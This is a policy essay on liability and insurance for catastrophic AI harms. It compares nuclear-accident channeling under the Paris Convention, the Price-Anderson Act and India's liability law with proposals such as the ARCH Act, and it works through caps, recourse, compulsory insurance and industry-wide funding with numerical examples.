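The standard example of legal channeling is Article 6 of the 1960 Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear accidents. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) reproduces the amended text with an official commentary. Victims can claim only from the plant's operator, or from its insurer where national law allows that. The treaty protects every company that helped to design, build, equip, run or repair the plant, although according to the commentary, ordinary law might well have let victims sue the supplier of a defective part. *Compensating Nuclear Damage* (Faure and Vanden Borre, 2008) describes the provisions of the 1963 Vienna Convention as similar.

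The nuclear clause channels liability to the utility that runs a reactor and excuses the companies that make it. Trout's clause would do the reverse, making the company that develops a model liable and excusing the businesses that run it. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a 1959 report by Harvard Law School and an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, justified legal channeling partly on the ground that a supplier no longer controls a component after delivering it. On this reasoning, an AI developer that keeps its model on its own servers resembles the utility because it retains control, while one that publishes its weights resembles the supplier. The nuclear precedent therefore offers little support for making developers exclusively liable for published models. A legislature that wants to do so needs another reason, such as that most people who download a model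 couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

Under the Paris Convention, the operator is whichever company the public authority has designated, and courts must accept the designation. An AI agency could likewise keep a register of models and the developer responsible for each. Victims would then know whom to sue, and companies that had modified or combined models would have to settle whether they counted as the responsible developer before an accident.

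Two features of the nuclear wording would cause trouble in an AI statute. First, read literally, it protects saboteurs from being sued by their victims. If someone deliberately causes an accident for which the operator is liable, the victims can claim only from the operator, which can then pursue the saboteur. Deliberate attacks are one of the main dangers of AI, and there is no good reason to stop a hospital from suing the hacker who shut it down. An AI clause should protect companies and people in the supply chain, but not anyone who meant to cause harm.

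The other problem is that the clause can bar claims for losses that the developer doesn't have to cover. The treaty lets countries choose whether to cover some kinds of loss, such as lost income from a damaged environment. If a country leaves one out, according to the commentary, victims can't use ordinary tort law to recover it from the operator. The 1997 amendment to the Vienna Convention goes further and provides that nobody is liable for such losses. If an AI statute copied this and left out distress without physical injury, a parent who watched the ammonia cloud reach a child's school would have no claim against the developer and would also lose any state-law claim against the warehouse. The clause should bar only claims for losses that the developer has to cover.

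The clause should also preserve contractual rights to compensation. The Paris Convention does this for property at the plant, and the same rule would let the warehouse sue the integrator over its ruined stock. The treaty lets each country decide whether a workers' compensation scheme that has paid an injured employee can reclaim the money from the operator. An AI statute should settle this issue, because the dock workers' claims could be among the largest in a leak.

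### One defendant or one policy

The Paris commentary justifies exclusive liability with the same two reasons that Trout gives for AI, undivided insurance and less litigation.

The insurance argument depends on how insurers limit their losses. Suppose insurers will together risk $20 billion on any one AI catastrophe, and a chip maker, a cloud company, a developer, an integrator and a deployer could each be sued for all the damage. A single accident could trigger all five policies, so the insurers have to count all five toward the $20 billion limit. If the companies buy equal amounts, each can get $4 billion of cover. If only the developer can be liable, it can buy the whole $20 billion.

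Now suppose an accident causes $15 billion of harm and a court holds only the developer responsible. With five policies, the developer's insurance pays $4 billion, and the victims have to seek the other $11 billion from its own assets while $16 billion of insurance held by the other companies goes unused. With one policy, insurance pays the full $15 billion. Five policies could also pay that much, but only if the victims' lawyers established that at least four of the companies were liable. (In practice insurers might sell a little more than $20 billion in total if they thought the five policies were unlikely to pay out in full together.)

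This is a good argument for having one insurance policy, but that policy can cover more than one defendant. Economic channeling under the Price-Anderson Act works this way. Faure and Vanden Borre report that after the Three Mile Island accident, one law firm represented the operator, the designer and the builder, since they had no reason to blame each other when the same insurance covered them all. In the AI example, the developer could buy a $20 billion policy that also covered the other four companies, and insurers would still be risking only $20 billion.

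Faure and Vanden Borre conclude that the American system is more efficient. They accept that legal channeling saves money by preventing overlapping lawsuits, but economic channeling saves nearly as much, and they doubt that the extra saving justifies the loss of deterrence and compensation. They also trace legal channeling to a narrower interest in protecting American reactor suppliers from lawsuits when they sold abroad. Vanden Borre had already called legal channeling an "inadequate legal construction" in the title of a 1999 essay.

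Their argument about deterrence is weaker than it looks. They describe suppliers under the Price-Anderson Act as still fully exposed to liability, but a supplier that loses a lawsuit pays nothing if the operator's insurance covers the judgment. American insurers generally can't recover money from someone their own policy covers, so the supplier would lose mostly time and reputation. Economic channeling therefore gives suppliers little more financial reason to be careful than legal channeling does, unless the policy makes them pay part of the loss.

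For an AI victim, legal and economic channeling would differ most when the insurance runs out or the developer never bought it. If the developer is strictly liable and its policy pays for everyone, the woman at the bus stop has little reason to try to prove that the warehouse was negligent, which is harder. If the policy is exhausted, she may still have a claim against the warehouse's own assets under economic channeling, but not under legal channeling. (The Price-Anderson Act removes most of this advantage by applying its overall cap to suppliers as well.) But legal channeling gives the warehouse certainty, which could matter to a small company deciding whether to use AI at all.

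### What careless companies would still have to pay

The most obvious objection to exclusivity is that a warehouse has less reason to install a second alarm if it can't be held liable. It would still have some reason to, because a leak would injure its staff and ruin its stock, and safety regulators could fine it. If the clause covers only catastrophes, the warehouse would also remain liable for small leaks, and an alarm that prevents a small leak will often prevent a large one.

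But if exclusivity applies only above a catastrophe threshold, other negligent parties have an incentive to show that an accident was severe enough to reach it. Suppose the developer becomes exclusively liable once a leak seriously injures 500 people, and each injury is worth $200,000 in damages. A negligent warehouse would owe $99.8 million if the leak seriously injured 499 people and nothing if it injured 500.

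A limited right of recourse would fix this. The developer would pay all the victims and could then recover up to $100 million if it proved that the warehouse had been negligent. The two companies would still argue about fault, but after the victims had been paid.

The Paris Convention allows much less recourse than this. An operator can recover only from a company that agreed to recourse in a contract, or from an individual who intended to cause nuclear damage, but not from that individual's employer. The commentary again cites insurance, since suppliers would each have to insure against the same accident if operators could freely recover from them, and the extra cost would do nothing for victims. The 1969 convention on oil spills from ships is different. According to the text on the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, victims can't sue the shipowner's servants or agents, but the owner keeps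 any right of recourse against third parties.

A cap on recourse answers most of the insurance objection. If the other four companies in the earlier example each faced recourse of up to $100 million, insurers would have to set aside at most $400 million for them, leaving $19.6 billion for the developer. Unlimited recourse would bring back the original problem, since each company might want $20 billion of cover.

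But a capped penalty is too small to prompt some worthwhile precautions. Suppose a second alarm costs $50,000 and the accident would do $10 billion of harm. If leaving the alarm out adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of the accident, the warehouse expects to pay $100,000 in recourse, so it buys the alarm. If leaving it out adds a 1 in 10,000 chance, the warehouse expects to pay only $10,000 and doesn't buy it, even though the alarm would prevent $1 million of expected harm. Unlimited recourse would help only if the warehouse's owner could pay billions. A regulation requiring an alarm that no software can switch off would work for warehouses of any size, and inspectors could easily check compliance.

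Faure and Vanden Borre describe another way American nuclear law charges suppliers. A 2007 statute makes them share the cost of American payments to an international compensation fund after a foreign accident. The government sets each supplier's share with a formula based on what the supplier sold, how much of it, and how hazardous it was. Nobody has to prove that a supplier caused the accident. A similar formula for AI could charge integrators more for agents that control physical equipment, but careful integrators would pay less only if the formula included safety precautions as well as sales.

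Exclusivity also prevents victims from suing other companies that could afford to pay. If losses come to $12 billion and the developer's insurance and assets to $5 billion, victims are left $7 billion short, even if a company they could otherwise have sued is worth $50 billion. A legislature could avoid this by protecting other companies from lawsuits only if the developer has the required insurance. Under the Paris Convention, the operator gives the carrier of nuclear material a certificate stating the amount, type and duration of its insurance, and the insurer may not later dispute those details. An AI developer could likewise give each integrator a certificate, which customers further down the chain could also rely on. Anyone who used an uninsured developer's model could be sued for the harm it caused.

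The remaining objection concerns suppliers whose carelessness leads to a catastrophe. Almost every country's law places nuclear liability on the operator alone, but Ameye (2010), in *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator*, asks whether architects and engineers should be liable too. The 1959 Harvard report answered worries about poor work by arguing that operators would choose only suppliers with the best reputations for safety. That is plausible for a utility buying a reactor, and fairly plausible for an AI developer renting computing from one of a few cloud companies. A developer is much less likely to be that selective about the thousands of businesses that buy access to its model, so the rule needs recourse or regulation for them in particular.

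### India's experiment with supplier recourse

India tried a broader right of recourse. Its 2010 nuclear liability act made operators pay victims up to 15 billion rupees (about $160 million at recent exchange rates) without proof of fault. Like the Paris Convention, it let an operator recover from a supplier if their contract provided for it, or from a person who meant to cause damage. It also allowed recourse when defective equipment or substandard services caused an accident, even if the supplier had never agreed to it.

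India had reasons to want this. The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people, and the company settled for $470 million. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences adds that India's nuclear operators were all state-controlled companies with far less money than their foreign suppliers, so a rule that held only operators liable would have left the cost with the Indian public.

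India had set aside sites for reactors from General Electric and Westinghouse, but neither company built any, and in 2015 General Electric's chief executive ruled out investing under the law. A planned French plant at Jaitapur, on the west coast, also did not reach a final contract. Russia's state-owned nuclear company continued to build reactors at Kudankulam, in the south, under agreements between the two governments.

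The government tried to reassure suppliers without changing the act. Rules issued in 2011 let contracts limit recourse to the value of the contract or the operator's own liability, whichever was smaller. In 2015 Indian insurers set up a 15-billion-rupee pool that could cover suppliers as well as operators. These measures limited the sums at stake, but suppliers also worried about another section of the act, which preserved other Indian laws and might have let victims sue them directly. The government insisted that the section didn't allow such suits, but no court had ruled on the question.

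In December 2025 India replaced the act. The new law removes recourse for defective equipment and services but keeps it where a contract provides for it or the damage was intentional, as in the Paris Convention. The law also opens the nuclear industry to private companies, so if foreign suppliers return, it will be hard to tell how much the change in recourse contributed.

The liability rule was only one reason so little was built. Foreign reactors were expensive, local people protested some of the sites, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after losses on American projects. Still, the suppliers' objections are informative because the operator's maximum liability was tiny compared with the price of a large reactor. A supplier that feared only that sum could have added it to the price. Suppliers could not easily price the possibility of unlimited claims under other laws, decades after delivery.

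An AI statute that allows recourse should therefore cap the amount, set a deadline, and make clear that victims can't bring the same claim another way. The comparison with India is limited because the companies facing recourse there sold to the operator, while most companies in an AI supply chain buy from the developer. But cloud and chip companies sell to developers, and they could respond as the reactor suppliers did, by refusing to deal or demanding contractual protection.

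### Passing costs to customers by contract

Even without a right of recourse, a developer can use its prices and license terms to make customers careful. Suppose the developer expects to pay $60,000 a year for catastrophes at a typical automated warehouse, but only $10,000 if the warehouse has an independent alarm. It can charge the warehouse a safety fee equal to the expected cost. If the alarm costs $20,000 a year to run, the warehouse saves $30,000 a year by installing it. The developer can also forbid certain uses, require inspections, and cut off customers that break the rules.

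Under this arrangement, the developer acts somewhat like an insurer, charging riskier customers more. This works best for precautions that someone can easily check before an accident. An inspector can see whether an alarm is installed, but the developer can't easily find out whether the night crew reads the agent's reports. The developer also has to rely on the integrator to impose every requirement, and the integrator might rather keep its customer than enforce the developer's rules.

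Competition makes this harder because the warehouse can switch to a rival developer that underestimates the danger and charges no safety fee. Compulsory insurance would limit that problem if insurers can estimate the risk better than the rival can. Contracts also do nothing about people who use published weights without an account, or who steal a model.

A legislature must decide separately whether contracts can shift the cost of an accident. The Paris Convention allows this, so an operator with enough bargaining power can obtain an indemnity from a supplier. In AI, the developer is often much larger than the integrator, and the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) calls such contracts "predatory". An unlimited indemnity from a start-up with $3 million would make little difference to the developer after a $10 billion accident, but it could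 bankrupt the start-up. The legislature could allow indemnities up to the same $100 million cap as recourse, and require the integrator to have the insurance or assets to cover them. That would let larger companies allocate risk between themselves without making exclusivity meaningless.

### A clause that isn't exclusive

The ARCH Act looks exclusive at first because it exempts deployers, integrators, resellers, cloud and chip suppliers, users, companies that provide data or testing tools, and universities. The exemption excludes the developer and any affiliate under common control exercised through day-to-day authority over the frontier models. For example, a cloud company that rents computers to a developer is exempt unless it also directs the model's training.

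However, the Act makes the developer strictly but not exclusively liable, because the exemption applies only to liability under the Act and another section preserves every other claim under state law. If the ammonia leak injured 600 people, they could sue the developer without proving fault and also sue the warehouse and the integrator for negligence.

For victims this is better than exclusivity, because they gain a defendant without losing any. The warehouse also still has its usual reasons to be careful. But the Act lacks exclusivity's insurance advantage. All five companies in the earlier example could still be liable for the same accident, so each would want its own policy. The Act doesn't require the developer to buy a policy that covers the others.

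The Act's treatment of recourse is nearly the reverse of the Paris Convention's. Tsalidis's ban on indemnities applies even to contracts the companies sign after the accident. The Act lets a developer seek contribution from other frontier developers but doesn't say whether it can also seek it from a negligent warehouse. Many states let a defendant that has paid a victim recover part of the money from others liable for the same injury. A developer would argue that the Act preserves this right, because the claim would rest on the warehouse's negligence and not on the Act. The warehouse would reply that the legislature can't have meant to ban indemnities while letting the developer recover the same money through a lawsuit. The bill could settle the question with a sentence saying whether developers may seek contribution from parties other than frontier developers.

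| Law | Whom victims can sue | What the party that pays can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention | The operator or, in some countries, its insurer | Money promised in a contract, or damages from an individual who intended harm |
| Price-Anderson Act | Anyone legally responsible, with the operator's cover paying | Usually little, because the same cover protects the other companies |
| India's 2010 act | The operator; whether they could sue suppliers was disputed | The same as under the Paris Convention, plus recourse for defective equipment and services |
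| ARCH Act | The developer without proof of fault, and others under existing law | Contribution from other frontier developers; indemnities from other companies are void |

A legislature could turn the ARCH Act into an exclusive rule by replacing the section that preserves other claims. The new section would bar claims against the exempt companies for any loss the developer must pay under the Act, as long as the developer had the required insurance and the company had not intended the harm. The legislature could also allow capped recourse against negligent companies. Instead of barring claims, it could require the developer's policy to cover everyone who may be liable, as the Price-Anderson Act does. This second approach takes fewer rights away from victims and keeps most of the insurance benefit, so it seems the better starting point unless insurers refuse to sell such a policy.

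### Why a state can't do this alone

The ARCH Act is a bill for state legislatures, and a state can create a new kind of liability much more easily than it can make that liability exclusive. A state can abolish claims under its own tort law, but not claims under federal law or other states' laws.

Suppose the warehouse and the bus stop are on opposite sides of a river that forms a state border. The warehouse's state makes the developer exclusively liable, but the woman's state has no such law. She can sue the warehouse in her own state, where she was injured, and a court there will probably apply that state's negligence law. The warehouse's immunity in its own state would not normally protect it.

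The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Carroll v. Lanza* (1955). A Missouri subcontractor's employee was hurt working in Arkansas. Missouri's workers' compensation law barred him from suing the general contractor, but Arkansas law allowed it. The Court held that the Constitution did not require Arkansas to follow Missouri's exclusive rule, because a state has a legitimate interest in injuries within its borders.

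The ARCH Act's indemnity clause has the same weakness. It makes the forbidden contracts unenforceable "in any court of this State", so a developer might sue the integrator in another state's court, under a contract governed by another state's law. That court could choose to apply the ban, but it might not have to.

The limited reach of state law would weaken the insurance argument most. A cyberattack or a pandemic would probably injure people in many states at once. An integrator protected in one state would still need insurance for claims from the others, and insurers would have to reserve capacity for those claims. The companies would therefore get little of the benefit of an exclusive rule, despite bearing its political burden.

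Congress could solve the problem, because a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. It did so for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act, which since 1988 has let federal courts hear all the claims from an accident together. State tort law still supplies many of the rules in those cases, but only where it is consistent with the Act.

Without action by Congress, a state could at least let companies that lose lawsuits elsewhere recover the money from the developer. Under the Paris Convention, someone who has to pay victims under the law of a country outside the treaty acquires the victims' rights against the operator, up to the amount paid. A state could adopt the same rule for AI. If a court in another state ordered the warehouse to pay the woman $8 million, the warehouse could claim up to $8 million from the developer, provided the first state's statute covered her claim.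 The warehouse would still have to defend the original lawsuit, and the state would have to decide whether a negligent warehouse should recover the full amount.

States could also agree to recognize each other's exclusive rules. The Paris Convention does something similar by extending its benefits to certain non-member countries whose laws offer equivalent benefits and follow the same principles, including exclusive liability. But voluntary agreement is slow. Faure and Vanden Borre cite a 1999 calculation that only half of the ten countries with the most nuclear capacity had joined the international system, nearly four decades after the Paris Convention.

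## Setting a cap and making sure the money exists

An exclusive rule leaves victims with only the developer to sue, so a legislature has to make sure the developer can pay. A developer that could never pay for a disaster in full also has too little reason to prevent one.

Suppose a developer is worth $40 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs outsiders $100 billion. Safeguards costing $300 million would cut the chance to 0.5 percent. They would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, so they are worth buying. But even under strict liability, the developer can't lose more than its $40 billion. Halving the chance of that loss saves it only $200 million, so it doesn't buy them. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it affects even very rich companies if the possible disaster is large enough.

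Negligence works better in this example. A careless developer has a 1 percent chance of losing $40 billion, an expected loss of $400 million, while a careful one owes nothing. Spending $300 million on care therefore saves the developer $400 million in expected liability.

Compulsory insurance can restore the full incentive under strict liability. If the developer has to buy $100 billion of cover and the insurer can observe the safeguards, a fair premium is $1 billion a year without them and $500 million with them (treating the 1 percent as an annual chance and ignoring the insurer's costs and profit). But if the insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it has to charge them the same. The developer then saves nothing by being careful, a problem economists call moral hazard, and has less incentive to be careful than it would with no insurance.

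| Rule | What the safeguards save the developer | Does it spend the $300m? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $200m | No |
| Negligence, no insurance | $400m | Yes |
| Strict liability, $100bn of insurance priced on care | $500m | Yes |
| Strict liability, $100bn of insurance at a flat price | Nothing | No |

### Ramakrishnan's insolvency objection

Ramakrishnan uses this weakness of strict liability as an argument for negligence. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One creates a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but creates a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, a jury might excuse the developer for a disaster if it had chosen the safer release.

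He adds that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection from bankruptcy. The lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability, so decisions may pass to businesspeople and programmers who worry less about legal risk.

In his more detailed example, a developer with $5 billion faces a possible disaster costing $200 billion and chooses among three safety programs. The last two columns below add each program's cost to the expected losses.

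| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program. If courts treat the advanced program as reasonable care, negligence leads to a better result, because the developer can spend $50 million on that program and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan's numbers don't support his claim that negligence also gives a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program. If courts demanded that program, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, but it could choose the basic program and expect to lose only $60 million in total. Negligence reduces the judgment-proof problem but doesn't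 solve it, because a bankrupt company can't pay damages for negligence either.

The advantage of negligence also depends on courts recognizing carelessness. In the $40 billion example, if a careless developer expects to escape liability more than a quarter of the time, its expected loss falls below $300 million and it will skip the safeguards. Victims have enough trouble proving what a laboratory should have done that a one-in-four chance of escape is plausible.

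Supporters of strict liability can accept Ramakrishnan's economics and reply that insurance solves the problem better. This reply works only if insurers can supply enough cover and can tell how careful a developer is. Where they can't, Ramakrishnan has a good argument for keeping the fault requirement for the very largest disasters.

### How high to set the cap

A cap can bring back the judgment-proof problem. If the law caps the developer's liability at $60 billion and requires insurance for the full amount, the safeguards reduce the fair premium by exactly their $300 million cost. With any lower cap, the safeguards save the developer less than they cost, so it skips them.

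Trout nonetheless wants a cap, set well above what the developer owns, to keep premiums affordable. If the developer has to insure up to that cap, victims are better off than under unlimited liability that nobody can pay. Insurers traditionally want to know the most they could lose, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss as one of its conditions for insuring a risk. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe cover. At 8 percent, $100 billion of cover would cost $8 billion a year, eight times the expected loss in the example.

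Trout's figure of $200 billion is only an illustration, and he offers no evidence that developers would run out of useful precautions at that point. If $1.5 billion of safeguards would halve a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, they would reduce expected harm by $5 billion. With a $200 billion cap, they would be worth only $1 billion to the developer, less than they cost. Trout also argues that a higher cap would make developers do less, but that is a drawback only if the activity it discourages is worth its risks.

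The more immediate difficulty is that insurers can't supply anything like $200 billion. Trout later estimated that commercial insurers cover at most about $20 billion for any one company, usually through several policies. The whole American property and casualty industry has a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, and it needs that money for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else it insures.

For rich developers, the cap should be higher than the insurance, so that the developer's own money stays at risk. If a legislature set the cap at $20 billion so that insurance could cover all of it, the safeguards in the example would save only $100 million in premiums. That is half as much as they would save under strict liability with no cap or insurance.

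It also matters whether the developer or the insurer pays first. Weil would have the insurer pay only after the developer has used up its own assets. Suppose the developer pays the first $40 billion and the insurer pays the next $60 billion. The safeguards save the developer $200 million on its own share, whether or not the insurer notices them, so the premium has to reflect only a third of the $300 million they save the insurer. If the insurer paid from the first dollar, the premium would have to reflect three-fifths of a $500 million saving. Victims shouldn't have to wait while a court sells the developer's assets, so the insurer could pay them at once and then collect the developer's share.

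Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can make people pay twice for insurance, a cost these examples leave out. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If strict liability lets far more of them recover from companies, the companies buy insurance against the same losses, and customers pay for both policies. He argues that this can leave people worse off even if strict liability reduces accidents, unless the gain in safety exceeds the extra insurance cost. The objection is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, which would duplicate much less everyday cover than a general rule would.

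### Which developers could pay

In mid-2025, Trout examined whether frontier developers could survive an unexpected bill for $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, so they could survive it. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI, which was losing billions a year but might persuade investors to put in more. He thought Anthropic was the most likely of the other start-ups to raise the money.

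Investors then valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion. Such figures go out of date quickly, since OpenAI's revenue grew from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024. An agency should therefore check every year whether each developer is able to pay.

A developer with a high market value may still be unable to pay $100 billion or $200 billion. Victims can't collect its market value, which would fall sharply after a disaster. Much of what a young AI company owns is software, know-how and reputation, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Its engineers can also leave, and California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

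The responsible company may also be a subsidiary. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and courts seldom make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts. A statute should either make the parent guarantee the subsidiary's liability or count only the subsidiary's own assets when setting how much insurance it needs.

Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. That is one reason he now puts less weight on the judgment-proof problem. He may be right about a $20 billion accident, but no developer could pay for a $1 trillion one.

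### How the nuclear industry pays

The Price-Anderson Act deals with this problem by making the whole industry contribute. The operator of a large reactor must first have the most liability insurance that private insurers will sell, currently $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells this insurance, applies the limit to a whole site over the policy's lifetime, so two reactors at one plant share it.

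If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owner of every large reactor in the country has to contribute. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum charge at about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion for all 95 reactors. A 5 percent surcharge allowed by law brings the total, including the first $500 million, to a little over $16 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* also gives a total above $16 billion. Owners pay the charge in annual installments of about $25 million per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

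The total is also the cap on liability. If claims exceed it, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as the third layer of the scheme, but Congress has not set any money aside. Victims of a $30 billion accident would have about $16 billion available to them, and any further compensation would depend on Congress.

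The Supreme Court approved an earlier version of this arrangement in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). People living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas had challenged the cap, which was then $560 million. A federal trial court agreed that it was arbitrary and would encourage carelessness. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that Congress could rationally limit liability to persuade private companies to build reactors.

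The Court also found that the Act gave victims a fair substitute for ordinary lawsuits. Victims no longer had to prove fault after a serious accident, they were assured of a fund to pay claims, and Congress had committed to act if the fund ran out. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires a substitute. It doubted that the cap would make operators careless, because they still had to satisfy the licensing authorities and an accident would destroy their own plant.

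A federal cap for AI would probably survive the same challenge if it came with strict liability and a guaranteed fund. The argument that a cap wouldn't make developers careless would be weaker, since the United States doesn't license frontier models and a model can cause a disaster without damaging its developer's property. A state cap could be harder to defend. In 2010, Georgia's supreme court struck down a cap on some medical malpractice damages because it violated the right to a jury trial under the state's constitution.

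### An AI version with numbers

There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors, so each would have to contribute much more. Raising the nuclear industry's $15 billion from six developers would take $2.5 billion from each. The following sketch is for a larger total, raised from the developer worth $40 billion and five others.

| Who pays | Nuclear accident | AI disaster costing $100bn |
|---|---|---|
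| Insurance | $500m for the site | $2bn for the responsible developer |
| The responsible company's own money | Its share of the industry charge | The next $38bn |
| The rest of the industry | Up to $158m per reactor, about $15bn in all | Up to $8bn from each of five developers, $40bn in all |
| Cap | About $16bn | $80bn |
| Government | Whatever Congress approves | The remaining $20bn |

The $300 million safeguards would save the responsible developer about $200 million in payments from its own money and in insurance. They would also save the other five developers $200 million, because their $40 billion would be half as likely to be needed. If the scheme charged each developer an annual fee for the risk it created for the others, the safeguards would be worth buying even if the fee reflected only half of that saving. The nuclear scheme has no such fee, and every reactor of the same class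 faces the same maximum charge, however safely its owner runs it.

Trout and colleagues expect shared liability to encourage companies to police each other. Sharing liability would at least give developers a financial reason to ask what their competitors are doing. But a careful developer might resent owing $8 billion because another rushed a release, and a small developer couldn't pay that much. Each developer's share could depend on its revenue or computing power, with larger companies making up the difference.

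A more serious weakness is that an AI disaster could damage all the contributors at once. Reactor owners can go on selling electricity after an accident at someone else's plant, but after an AI disaster, governments might suspend several companies' models and investors might abandon the whole industry, just when the $8 billion bills came due. The law should therefore require each developer to back its share with collateral or a bank guarantee.

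Some of the money could come from catastrophe bonds. Investors put cash in a trust, earn high interest, and lose some or all of their cash if the specified disaster happens. The money is certain to exist, which makes the bonds expensive. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover. Investors would also still need someone to estimate the risk of an AI disaster.

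### What insurers exclude and offer

Insurers are mostly trying to limit what they might owe for AI. Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI accidents the insurer never considered when setting the price. Insurers call this "silent" coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such forms.

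A few specialist insurers now sell policies written for AI, covering problems such as false answers and leaked data. The largest limits are about $50 million. A 2025 post on the Institute for Law & AI's website, by an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, names Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the start-ups entering this market. Trout and colleagues think that large businesses could have billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards. (Trout and two of the others work for the same underwriting company, which would benefit from such a market.)

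Existing insurance would not help much after a catastrophe. According to Trout, current policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. He and his colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, at least for now. Three developers supply more than 80 percent of the business market, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

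That advice makes sense for insurers, but it would leave the warehouse without cover if a fault in the model caused the ammonia leak. The advice also strengthens the argument for insuring the developer, since one large policy with a known limit is easier to manage than thousands of small ones that might all pay out at once.

Waiting until after a disaster to settle these questions would be costly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Some construction projects stopped because lenders required cover that builders could no longer buy. Insurers returned to the market after Congress agreed to share future terrorism losses with them. If insurers withdrew in a similar way after an AI disaster, businesses could have to stop using models that had nothing to do with it.

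### Can insurers make developers safer?

Trout's proposal depends on insurers doing more than paying claims. His 2025 article warns against a broad requirement that many companies buy perhaps $100 million of cover. He argues that insurers would then compete on price, exclude the worst risks and learn what they had insured only when claims came in. Under his narrower plan, the few frontier developers would have to buy $2 billion policies from an insurer with a high financial rating.

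He would not let a developer satisfy the requirement through a captive, an insurance company that insures only its owner. Alphabet and Microsoft could easily use one, but a captive is unlikely to challenge its parent's plans. The text of Price-Anderson on OpenJurist is more permissive, and includes self-insurance among the kinds of financial protection that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may accept.

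Trout expects few ordinary insurers to offer much more than $500 million of cover. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that belongs to its customers and returns any surplus to them. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and pay for safety research that benefits all of them. Each developer has too little reason to fund such research alone, because its competitors can use the results.

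The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) note that insurance won't make companies bear the cost of their accidents unless the law holds them liable. An insurer has no reason to charge for harm that nobody can sue over.

In a 2022 article, Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that insurers usually make good regulators. An insurer that pays for safety research may lose the benefit when a competitor offers the newly safer customer a lower price. Strict requirements can drive customers away, and safety advice can expose the insurer to lawsuits if the advice is wrong. Trout replies that a single mutual insurer has no competitors, and its customers can't leave if the law requires them to have insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz are less skeptical about mutuals.

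In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to have great difficulty telling which AI companies are safer, based on the history of cyber insurance. A monopoly doesn't solve this problem. Insurers would probably base premiums on things they can easily check, such as a company's size and the industries it serves. Such premiums would be close to the flat price in the opening example, which removes the developer's reason to buy the safeguards.

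Trout concedes much of this. He notes that cyber insurers have priced their market as a whole fairly well. In 2017, the year of the enormous WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims were only 32.4 percent of premiums. But an insurer can profit from a thousand customers without knowing which of them are careless. His better answer is that insurers can refuse to cover companies that lack certain protections, as cyber insurers often do with companies that don't require a second proof of identity at login. Premiums based on size would also discourage developers from deploying risky models too widely, even if those premiums didn't reward care.

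A $2 billion policy also gives the insurer little financial reason to insist on safeguards, even if it understands what they do. In the opening example, the $300 million safeguards would save it only $10 million in expected claims. The mutual might fund shared safety research, but halving the risk of all six developers would save it just $60 million. The industry-wide charge in the sketch would change this, because the mutual's members would have $40 billion at stake in each other's conduct.

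Strict liability would also help the mutual focus on safety. Courts judge negligence partly by industry practice. Trout notes that a monopoly insurer could therefore save money by keeping industry safety standards low, since safety research that raised them would make more of its customers look careless. Under strict liability, lower standards wouldn't reduce what the insurer had to pay. The mutual could still lobby for a narrower liability law or a lower cap, so a legislature shouldn't treat its advice on either as neutral.

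### Losses beyond any insurance

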